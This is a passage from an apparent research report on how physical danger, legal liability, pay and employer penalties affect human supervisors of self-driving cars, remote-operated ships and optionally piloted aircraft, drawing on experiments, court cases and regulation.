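Eriksson and colleagues also cite a much faster figure from Google, whose professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to 272 failures of its self-driving software on public roads. People driving ordinary cars take slightly longer, about one second, to respond to a sudden event. Trained people on board can therefore react very quickly, but Google had no remote group for comparison.

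### Feeling as if one were there

If danger matters because people feel exposed to it, remote staff who feel as if they were in the vehicle might supervise better. In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) had 16 people monitor four simulated vehicles, both on a wall of ordinary screens and in a virtual-reality headset. In each 15-minute session, participants had to call out 18 relevant alerts, such as a low battery or a frozen camera, and ignore 18 irrelevant ones. They reacted about as quickly in the headset but missed 7.6% more of the relevant alerts.

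This is one of the few experiments in which participants watched instead of driving, but it provides little evidence about the effect of feeling exposed to danger. The headset displayed a copy of the control room, so a fully immersed participant would have felt present at a virtual desk, not in a car. Missing a battery warning is also not frightening. In a second experiment, participants complained that the headset was heavy and the picture blurred at the edges, which could explain the extra misses.

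In Hans and Adamy's survey of 19 people who drive real cars remotely for work, 17 said that experience had influenced how they drove. One, who had driven over 2,000 km remotely, reported being "safer/more defensive". This self-report suggests that the driver was not reckless, but it describes the effect of gaining experience rather than the effect of being out of danger.

Researchers could measure felt exposure more directly. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) used a questionnaire to measure how strongly people crossing a road on foot felt that "If something happened to the avatar, it was happening to you". A remote overseer could answer the same question about the car. If overseers who felt more exposed also missed fewer hazards, that would be some evidence that shared fate improves supervision, although conscientious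 people might both report feeling more exposed and miss fewer hazards.

### An experiment that would answer the question

An overseer's location usually determines whether a failure can hurt them. To separate the effects of location and danger, an experiment needs to include overseers who are on board but safe from a failure, and remote overseers whom a failure could hurt.

Experimenters could create these groups by substituting a mild shock for injury. Unlike the shocks in the anxiety experiments, this one would come only when the overseer missed a failure that would have hurt the people in the vehicle.

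| | Exposed | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | Rides in a moving car and receives a shock after such a miss | Same ride, no shock |
| Remote | Sits on a motion platform in a building and receives the same shock after such a miss | Same seat, no shock |

All four groups would use the same console with the same delay, and those in the car would not be able to look out of the windows. People can learn to work this way. *Plausibility of Human Remote Driving* describes a test driver who used live camera views on a closed track and kept to the lane better after a few laps.

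The hazards in these experiments could be virtual. *High Speed Emulation in a Vehicle-in-the-Loop Driving Simulator* (2022) describes a simulator in which a person rides in a real car but sees a computer-generated scene. An overseer could feel the car brake and turn on an empty track while virtual lorries and pedestrians appeared on screen.

Half of the staged failures should threaten the vehicle's occupants, and half should threaten only someone outside, such as a cyclist. If sharing the danger improves supervision equally in both cases, it probably makes people watch more carefully in general, not just for threats to themselves. The researchers should also count collisions in which the overseer's intervention injures someone outside, for example when the overseer brakes unnecessarily in front of a motorcyclist.

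They would have to score missed hazards and needless interventions separately too. *Beyond detection rate* makes the general case for this in research on long watches. A person may catch more hazards because they are better at telling hazards from harmless events, or just because they respond more readily to everything. The standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

sensitivity = z(share of hazards caught) − z(share of harmless events that led to an intervention)

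where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the experiment produced these invented results.

| Group | Hazards caught | Interventions in harmless events | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |
| Protected | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |

The exposed group missed only a third as many hazards as the unexposed group, mainly because it intervened more readily. The two groups were almost equally good at telling a hazard from a harmless event. A company might therefore get the same result by telling remote staff to stop the car whenever they were in doubt. If exposure had made people better at telling the two apart, it would have had an effect that such an instruction could not produce.

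The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is a machine that almost never fails. Suppose exposure to danger cuts missed hazards from 30% to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 staged failures in the exposed group and 290 in the protected group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if every failure counted as independent evidence. At one failure per 20 hours, participants would have to watch for a total of 11,600 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the total would be 5.8 million hours.

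Any feasible experiment would have to use a machine that fails far more often than a mature robotaxi. Researchers could at least compare two failure rates, such as one every two hours and one every 20 hours. If sharing the danger helped less as failures became rarer, as the moral hazard argument implies it will once they are rare enough, that would be a reason to doubt that it helps in a mature robotaxi. Participants should also work full shifts for several weeks, so that they have time to get used to the danger.

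### How much danger is acceptable?

A mild shock is a weak substitute for a crash. Some people might put up with an occasional shock so they can look at their phones, but they would never knowingly risk a broken neck to do so. An experiment that found shocks had no effect would therefore not prove that mortal danger has none.

Researchers cannot ethically put volunteers at serious risk to test whether sharing the danger improves supervision. They could make volunteers overestimate the danger, for example by not telling them about a backup brake. But an ethics committee would have good reason to object to frightening people by deceiving them, and volunteers who discovered the deception would stop being afraid.

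It would be more realistic to study people who already face the danger at work. A company that employs both safety drivers and remote supervisors could randomly assign willing staff to the car or the desk each month and stage small, harmless errors in the software. This would add little to the risk that safety drivers already take. Unless the company gave both groups the same screens and delay on a closed track, people in the car would also see better, which could affect the results.

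In an experiment on public roads, the remotely supervised cars would need a safety driver on board as a backup, as in the Vay training that Hans and Adamy studied. For a fair comparison, the cars with an overseer on board would need the same backup. But an overseer who knows that a colleague is ready to brake has less to fear, so the backup would remove some of the danger whose effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

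## What do law, employers and pay give an overseer to gain or lose?

An overseer who cannot be injured in a crash may still lose their job or go to prison because of it. Safety drivers risk both these penalties and injury. The best-known case is Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum prison term of one year, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

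Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports conflicting accounts of what distracted the driver. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. If so, she was looking at something related to her job but was no more likely to see the woman in the road.

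Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The county that includes Tempe referred the case to Yavapai County because it had taken part in a public safety campaign with the company, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). In March 2019, Yavapai's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) reported. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's weak oversight of its drivers eight months later. Arizona's governor did ban Uber's tests, though, and the company withdrew its self-driving cars from the state.

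Evidently, neither the danger nor the threat of prosecution kept Vasquez watching the road. But no self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian before, so she may never have imagined being charged. Safety drivers today can read about what happened to her, but nobody seems to have measured whether that makes them more careful.

### Blame for the nearest human

Vasquez may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

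Vasquez fits the idea only partly. She had a working brake and would have had time to use it if she had been watching, so it is fair to hold her responsible for looking away. But Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic brakes, built a delay into its own braking system and cut the crew to one, and she could not change any of those decisions. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, although the company had made several mistakes before hers.

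Overseers on board seem more likely to end up in this position. Police find a safety driver in the driver's seat at the scene and can charge them under existing careless-driving offences. A remote assistant may be one of several people who helped the car that day and may work in another state. After the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company lost its permits, but there is no record of anyone prosecuting the contractors in Arizona.

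Remote drivers have much greater criminal liability than remote assistants, as the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, told the British government in *Remote Driving* (2023). A remote driver could be prosecuted over bald tyres that a colleague should have checked. In one of the paper's examples, the data link fails and the car drifts into the opposite lane. The link returns, but the car hits something before the remote driver can steer it back.

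The Law Commission therefore proposed a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed company. A court would ask what a competent and careful driver would have done at the same desk with the same signal. If such a driver would not have known of the problem, or could not have avoided the offence, the remote driver would be not guilty and the regulator would investigate the company instead. Nobody has proposed a similar defence for safety drivers whose employers switch off a car's automatic braking, although they might deserve it just as much.

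The moral crumple zone thus seems to depend more on whether the law classes someone as a driver than on where they sit, and that classification can depend on how the car's software responds to an instruction. Suppose an assistant tells a car to stop. The Law Commission would say the assistant has only assisted if the car changes lanes by itself and pulls in at the roadside, but has driven the car if it simply brakes in its lane.

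### Who answers for a remote overseer?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this person need not watch the road and is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car properly asks them to take over and they don't do so in time. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but it is not expected to be fully in force until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

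Such a person could die in a crash for which no court could convict them. The law gives them a reason to respond when the car alerts them, but only their own safety and their concern for others give them a reason to look up before then. A remote driver has full criminal liability but is in no physical danger.

If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator will be responsible for the journey. The Department for Transport expects some operators to contract out their remote work, but those operators will remain legally responsible. An operator must show that it is of good repute and has enough money, so a regulator should always be able to take action against one that can pay.

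London's first robotaxi service uses cars that Wayve supplies to Uber. They are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human on board. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless taxis in May 2026, but the service had not used it by September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

Remote driving from abroad worried the Law Commission more than most other arrangements. Companies might set up control centres in Estonia or Belarus, where drivers cost less. British police could not breathalyse a driver there who seemed drunk, and British inspectors could not visit the centre. Extradition would be slow and might fail. The Law Commission recommended making it a criminal offence to drive a vehicle in Britain remotely from abroad, and letting police seize the vehicle. This is a sensible remedy because the vehicle is in Britain,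 where police can reach it.

It also recommended that insurers pay victims without anyone having to prove fault. Otherwise an injured person might have to sue the remote driver's employer, the phone network and the software developer while each blamed the others. Because payment wouldn't depend on the driver, no-fault insurance would compensate the victim even if the driver had disappeared, but it would do little to make the driver careful.

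In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, whoever was at fault. The technical supervisor is not legally the driver but can be liable for neglecting duties such as switching the vehicle off when necessary. A remote driver under the 2025 ordinance is legally the driver. In California, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a notice of non-compliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule.

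| Rules | Who answers for a remote overseer's mistake | Can local authorities reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 Act | The licensed operator | Yes, through its licence |
| Law Commission's advice | The remote driver, unless the defence applies, and the licensed company | Yes, if the ban on driving from abroad works |
| Germany, technical supervisor | The keeper for compensation, and the supervisor for neglected duties | The keeper, yes |
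| Germany, remote driver | The keeper and the driver | The keeper, yes |
| California, traffic violations | The manufacturer | Yes |

### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

In the United States, the question of which overseers the law can reach came up in February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company had assistants in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) later found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies to use overseas assistants, and the only one where a substantial share had no US driving licence.

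Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, wrote to the transport secretary that such workers are outside US jurisdiction. He feared that someone who "will not face the consequences of their actions" might make reckless decisions. His reasoning is the same as in the argument for shared fate, except that the consequences are legal rather than physical.

Carter has a point about the courts. An American state can often charge a person abroad whose act causes harm inside it, and the United States has an extradition treaty with the Philippines, but few prosecutors would pursue someone overseas over one careless answer. His example is less convincing. He cites a lorry driver who, he writes, caused a pile-up in California that killed three people. That driver was in his own cab on an American motorway, so he could have been hurt in the crash and local police could arrest him.

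The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, within reach of American courts. Those courts can also reach Waymo, wherever its staff work, and the company's overseas assistants don't handle collisions. A ban on overseas assistants would therefore add less accountability than Carter suggests, unless prosecutors started charging assistants in the United States.

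Senator Markey's promised bill would also set standards for where assistants work and what qualifications they need. But in the letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

### Does having to answer for mistakes make people check?

Psychologists have tested a milder form of accountability, in which people expect to justify their performance to someone afterwards. The experiments mostly concern automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when people follow a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

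Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows how large these errors can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target and responded to gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to prompt them about six events, and they missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. It also gave six wrong instructions, of which they followed 3.92 on average. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 main events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid, because it was usually right.

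*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) then tested whether accountability would help in a similar task. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to account only for how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target. People apparently take more care over whatever they will have to explain, so an employer who judges remote assistants by their speed should not expect more careful answers.

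The effect is less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that telling some of them they would be accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who already felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors. Pilots answer for their flights every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case feeling accountable need not be what reduced the errors.

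No exact repetition of the 2000 experiment has turned up, but several later studies test the same idea.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes identifying targets, unless they were held accountable. This agrees with the original result.

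*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) is more relevant to remote staff, who often work without a manager beside them. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently and got different scores, but did not differ significantly in how accountable they said they felt. The study also cannot separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of believing that data were being collected.

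*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Reading about one's responsibility is weaker than expecting to explain oneself to someone, which may be why the result differs from the flight experiments. Companies may do more good by showing overseers the machine's past mistakes than by reminding them that they will be responsible for the next one.

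Money has a modest effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people obscure questions about films, chosen so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. People could always decline to answer. In some conditions they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The results below are from an experiment with 843 people, where the researchers repeated the stakes before every question.

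| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. A remote assistant faces a similar choice when a car proposes a plan in an unclear scene and the assistant must either approve it or keep the car waiting. Ten cents is a tiny stake compared with a job, but participants met bad advice on almost every question, while an assistant who sees one bad plan in a thousand gets little practice at refusing.

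None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to get used to being accountable, and none put anyone in danger, so they can't show whether accountability works as well as fear of injury.

### What employers reward

A company testing its software may not want its safety drivers to intervene early, because when a driver brakes, the company never learns whether the software would have handled the situation. For years, California also published how often drivers took over from each company's test cars, so every takeover could make the software look worse.

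Tesla's test drivers reportedly felt this pressure. Teslarati, citing Business Insider, reported that Tesla encouraged drivers to avoid taking over on "critical" routes and simulated difficult situations on "adversarial" routes. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* describes drivers who intervened only at the last possible moment, to produce training data. If these accounts are right, the job gave drivers a reason to wait, but their own danger gave them a reason to brake that someone at a desk under the same instructions would have lacked.

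Javier Medrano sued Tesla in 2026 over his dismissal. He had managed its test drivers in Houston from October 2024 until 1 May 2025, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*. He alleges that the team grew to 38 drivers with no other manager, although Tesla's policy called for one manager for every 15 drivers. According to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026), the cars ran around the clock in three shifts. He had to review driving videos, ride along with drivers, handle incidents and stay on call all week.

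BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* dates the incident at the centre of the case to 2.05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, when another vehicle sideswiped one of the test cars. Medrano says he answered the driver's call while practically asleep, gave the wrong advice and remembered none of it the next day. He alleges that when he told the personnel department, it suggested he set his phone to "Do Not Disturb", and that his boss told him to delegate better. Tesla dismissed him a month later.

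These are one side's allegations, and The Next Web reported that Tesla had not commented publicly. Medrano is also seeking his job back and lost pay, so he stands to gain if his account is believed. If it is accurate, though, the drivers' own danger did not get them a manager who was awake, and the people who decided on staffing were not in the cars.

Pay affects how much an overseer fears dismissal. Suppose a remote overseer earns $2 an hour more than any other employer would pay, expects to stay for another 4,000 hours, and would need four weeks to find new work at $25 an hour. If dismissed, the overseer would lose $8,000 in extra pay and $4,000 in wages while out of work, or $12,000 in all. Someone who could start an equally good job the next day would lose almost nothing.

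What the employer punishes matters even more. In the moral hazard example, close attention was worth $30 an hour to a safety driver who feared a serious injury. If this remote overseer's employer dismisses people only after uncaught failures, attention to the same machine is worth 36 cents an hour to the overseer. If a camera has a 1 in 100 chance each hour of catching an overseer on the phone, and the employer dismisses anyone it catches, staying off the phone is worth $120 an hour.

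These numbers are invented, but they suggest that ordinary employers could give remote staff a stronger reason to behave well than danger gives a safety driver. Employers would have to use their cameras, which Uber rarely did before the Tempe crash. Cameras can keep staff off their phones but can't stop them daydreaming at the screen, because the footage shows only where their eyes are pointing.

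Some overseers work for contractors rather than for the company whose software they oversee. Transdev employs test drivers for Waymo, and contractors supplied Cruise's remote staff. Workers who expect the contract to end soon have less to lose, and the software company may feel less need to know how tired or distracted they are. We found no study comparing how well contractors and direct employees monitor these systems.

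### Where penalties misfire

Developers told the Law Commission that "well trained, well-supported and highly monitored professional drivers" in a control centre would do better than today's motorists. The Law Commission was less sure, and listed detachment among the hazards of remote driving because someone in no danger may have to fight the impression of playing a video game.

The developers' claim is plausible where the employer can see the lapse and the penalty follows quickly. Penalties also have an advantage over danger, because fear of prison gives a safety driver a selfish reason to protect people outside the vehicle. But prosecution alone is a poor substitute because it is rare, and Vasquez was sentenced five years after the crash.

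Penalties can also make people defensive. If an employer punishes an assistant for approving a bad crossing but never for a needless wait, the assistant's safest choice is always to wait. During the San Francisco power cut, always waiting would have left even more cars standing at dark junctions. A fairer system would review a random sample of approvals and refusals and judge each against what a careful person would have done with the same pictures. This would also hold assistants accountable for accuracy, an approach that worked in the 2000 experiment.

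Concealment is harder to prevent, because the people who know most about a mistake have the most to fear from describing it. Waymo's test drivers were reluctant to admit they were tired, even to a colleague in the next seat. One of Cruise's remote assistants declined to be interviewed about the San Francisco crash. Companies also hide information. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the same crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

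The Law Commission wants to make it a crime for a remote-driving company to withhold or misrepresent safety information when it applies for a licence. That should make companies more honest, but it would do little to encourage an assistant who has just approved the wrong plan to report it. Employers could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, and reserve dismissal for misconduct such as watching television on shift.

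## What do optionally crewed craft and robotaxis show about taking people off board?

When an overseer moves from a machine to a desk, the penalties, pay and danger all change, and usually the machine does too. With optionally crewed craft, the machine could stay the same. A ship built to sail with or without people can make the same crossing with a captain on the bridge one week and nobody there the next. If its owner kept good records of both crossings, we could estimate what the people on board contributed. But most owners have used such craft to remove people one at a time, often for reasons unrelated to how well those people supervised.

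### Three cargo ships in Norway

The Yara Birkeland is an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn to the Norwegian port of Brevik. The trip takes about an hour. According to Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, the ship can navigate itself or sail under remote control.

The electric ship Yara Birkeland made its first autonomous voyage, with people supervising, in March 2023. A year later it still carried a crew of three to watch over it, and its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, gave both "regulatory issues" and safety as reasons. Two other electric ships, Marit and Therese, cross the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* reports that in mid-2026 Marit was still awaiting final approval to cross without a crew, and sailed with two people on board who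 could take control if necessary.

Only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore on these three ships. One engineer now oversees the machinery of all three from a control room run by Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Massterly won approval to cover one ship from shore in July 2025 and two in October, then began a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

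Moving the engineer ashore first makes sense. As Kongsberg points out, a chief engineer already spends much of the time monitoring automatic systems, and an alarm can look the same on a screen ashore. A navigator depends more on looking out the window and feeling the ship move. The routes are also short, so a technician can meet a faulty ship at the quay. The companies want to move the navigator next and the captain last.

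Their reasons are mostly economic. Massterly lists savings on crew and cabins, more room for cargo and lower energy use. SINTEF adds working hours that suit family life better and a shortage of seafarers, which a 2021 industry report predicted would reach about 89,000 officers by 2026. Kongsberg also expects safer operations. It may be right, but there seem to be no published figures comparing how often something went wrong with the engineer on board and with the engineer ashore.

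Reach Subsea, a Norwegian survey company, has gone straight to vessels with nobody on board, and now has one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters. To do this, the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels, according to Bjørg Mathisen Døving, a vice-president of its uncrewed business, quoted in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026).

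SINTEF estimates that replacing a large offshore ship with the 24-metre Reach Remote 1 cuts emissions by 90% and the need for crew by 75%. Much of the emissions reduction presumably comes from leaving out what people need to live on board, so an owner who keeps a cabin for an occasional supervisor gives up some of that reduction. Optional crewing at sea may therefore be temporary, which would leave only a few years to compare the same ship with and without people.

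### A captain who is not on the ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties between 2018 and 2021.

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with some automated processes | Yes, ready to take control |
| 2 | People in another place | Yes, able to take control |
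| 3 | People in another place | None |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

Real ships don't always fit a single degree, because companies move jobs ashore one at a time. The Yara Birkeland has features of both the first and second degrees, because its engineer is ashore and its navigator is on the bridge.

The IMO adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. Such ships must be as safe as conventional ones, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Governments have been able to apply the code voluntarily since 1 July. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. An advanced draft also covered ships with a crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface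 Ships*. That matters because few cargo ships are likely to operate without any crew on board soon. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes an industry turning from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is an executive at ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. A master ashore could still lose their career if the ship sank, but would not be in physical danger.

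In 2018 the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, surveyed nearly 900 maritime professionals. About 85% thought uncrewed, remotely controlled ships would threaten safety at sea, and almost as many saw automation as a threat to jobs. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to call these ships unsafe, but they also know the work better than most of those proposing to change it.

Part of their case concerns pressure from head office to keep to a schedule, which captains faced long before autonomous ships. The main international convention on ship safety forbids owners from blocking a decision that a captain makes for safety's sake. That independence will be harder to protect when the captain works in the company's own control room, near the people who sell the cargo space. But being on board does not guarantee a cautious decision. In 2015 the captain of the American cargo ship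 El Faro, relying on outdated forecasts, sailed close to a hurricane, and all 33 people on board died.

Another concern for seafarers is that an operator in a shore control centre may have to watch several ships at once. The European research project MUNIN, for which Porathe and colleagues did their work on ship sense, planned for one operator to watch six. An operator who had to take over one of them would be at much the same disadvantage as a remote assistant who joins a situation halfway through.

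### US Navy ships with and without a crew

The US Navy has sailed uncrewed ships much further. Seapower's *Sea Hunter MDUSV Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy* describes a round trip between San Diego and Pearl Harbor by the Sea Hunter, a 132-foot vessel built by the defence company Leidos. Nobody lived on board, but people from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. Fortune reported that on the way out, an engineer and other staff crossed to the ship in an inflatable boat and corrected a fault with a simple software change. The ten-day trip back passed without incident. The voyage is good evidence that the software could steer across an ocean, but weaker evidence that the ship could manage with nobody nearby.

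In August 2023 Sea Hunter and a sister ship, Sea Hawk, left California for five months in the Pacific with two larger vessels, Ranger and Mariner. Staff controlled all four from a centre in California or from another Navy ship. According to Navy Times' *US Navy’s four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024), the ships sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles and spent up to 50 days at a time at sea, "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode. DefenseScoop's *Navy’s robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024) reports that Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, which have no toilets or running water, carried people only when entering and leaving port.

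Ranger and Mariner can sail with or without a crew, but the published mileage doesn't allow a comparison, because it combines all four vessels and does not separate miles with people on board from miles without. The two ships spent the vast majority of the deployment in autonomous mode, but they may still have had people on board during that time. A ship can steer itself while its crew sleeps below, and the unit's commander, Jeremiah Daley, came home with a small crew and those two vessels.

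Much of a crew's work on such a ship is repair. Before the deployment, a Leidos manager told Seapower (2023) that people on board normally helped when a system failed, and that an automatic or semi-automatic response would now have to replace them. Leidos also stocked Ranger and Mariner with hundreds of spare parts, which a person would have to install.

The US defence research agency DARPA has removed the option of a crew altogether from its ship Defiant, which has no accommodation for people. DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026) lists the expected advantages as smaller size, lower cost, greater reliability and a better chance of surviving rough seas or an attack. DARPA designed the ship to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention, but it has not yet done so. After sailing another 1,000 nautical miles autonomously in 2025, it spent the winter in port while engineers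 made changes to improve its reliability, according to DARPA.

The Navy's top officer, Daryl Caudle, wants uncrewed vessels to carry food and spare parts to other ships "without risking humans", according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. An analyst cited in the article thinks the Navy needs them because its fleet is shrinking and overworked. In October 2026 the Navy confirmed that a medium-sized uncrewed vessel had sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt (*Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). The Navy hopes to give such vessels more to do (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Sailing with the carrier group could test the vessel better than an exercise, because it has to keep up with crewed ships on a working deployment. But the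 crewed ships are different machines, so even a good record would not show what a crew on the uncrewed vessel would have added.

### Aircraft that can fly without their pilots

Developers of optionally piloted aircraft usually start with a safety pilot in the cockpit who watches the software and can take the controls. The K-MAX, a single-seat cargo helicopter, later flew missions with nobody on board. From December 2011, the US Marine Corps used two of them to deliver supplies in Afghanistan, which spared lorry crews from driving on roads where there might be bombs.

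One crashed in June 2013 while delivering a load, injuring nobody. It met a tailwind where its operators had expected a headwind, and the load began to swing beneath it. Military investigators concluded that the operators on the ground could have prevented the crash by intervening earlier and using current weather reports. A pilot on board would probably have felt the swinging sooner and would have had an urgent reason to stop it, but might have died if the attempt failed.

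Later flights have been demonstrations. In February 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter flew for about half an hour in Kentucky with nobody on board, under a DARPA programme. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane, for about 12 minutes while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. Both aircraft had flown many times with safety pilots. One short flight is too little to compare with that record, especially as the organisers chose the day carefully and would have postponed if anything had looked wrong.

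### One pilot in the cockpit and one on the ground

Nobody is close to flying an airliner without a pilot on board, so the debate is about whether two pilots must always be at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines now put three or four pilots on the longest flights so that two are always at the controls, and under this proposal they could use fewer. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole trip.

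A study commissioned by EASA and led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall ill, fall asleep, make a mistake that nobody catches, or need the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency would share the danger with everyone else on board and have every reason to help, but would need time to think clearly first.

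NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins studied using a pilot on the ground as backup for single-pilot flights. The ground pilot would look after several flights at once and, if one got into trouble, hand over the others. The pilot of that flight would then have a colleague's full attention, though the colleague would have joined partway through.

Two NASA experiments tested parts of this idea in simulators. Randall Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared how two-pilot crews and pilots flying alone handled equipment failures. Every pilot coped, but those flying alone had a much heavier workload and rated their own performance and safety as worse. Joel Lachter and colleagues (2014) had pairs of pilots fly either side by side or in separate rooms. The separated pairs could still handle the flight, but pilots preferred to be together, and when apart each sometimes lost track of what the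 other was doing. Nobody is in physical danger in a simulator, so these results are about communication and workload. They are still more informative than most of what the operators of real craft have published, because the researchers changed the crew and kept the aircraft the same.

Airline pilots' unions in Europe and North America oppose both kinds of flight. They argue that a second pilot catches small errors throughout a flight, not just in emergencies, that a data link can fail or be attacked, and that the real motive is to save money. The unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs. EASA does not share that interest, and its study reached a similar conclusion about the cruise.

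The proposal also leaves open who decides that the pilot on board is unfit to fly, and better equipment won't settle that. The ground pilot cannot prevent another Germanwings crash if the pilot on board can refuse a takeover, but if the ground pilot can overrule the cockpit, a false alarm or an intruder on the data link could take a sound aircraft away from a healthy pilot. Passengers might reasonably want the person who would die with them to have the final say, although passengers on the Germanwings flight needed protection from the pilot who died with them.

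### Tesla's monitors and Aurora's observer

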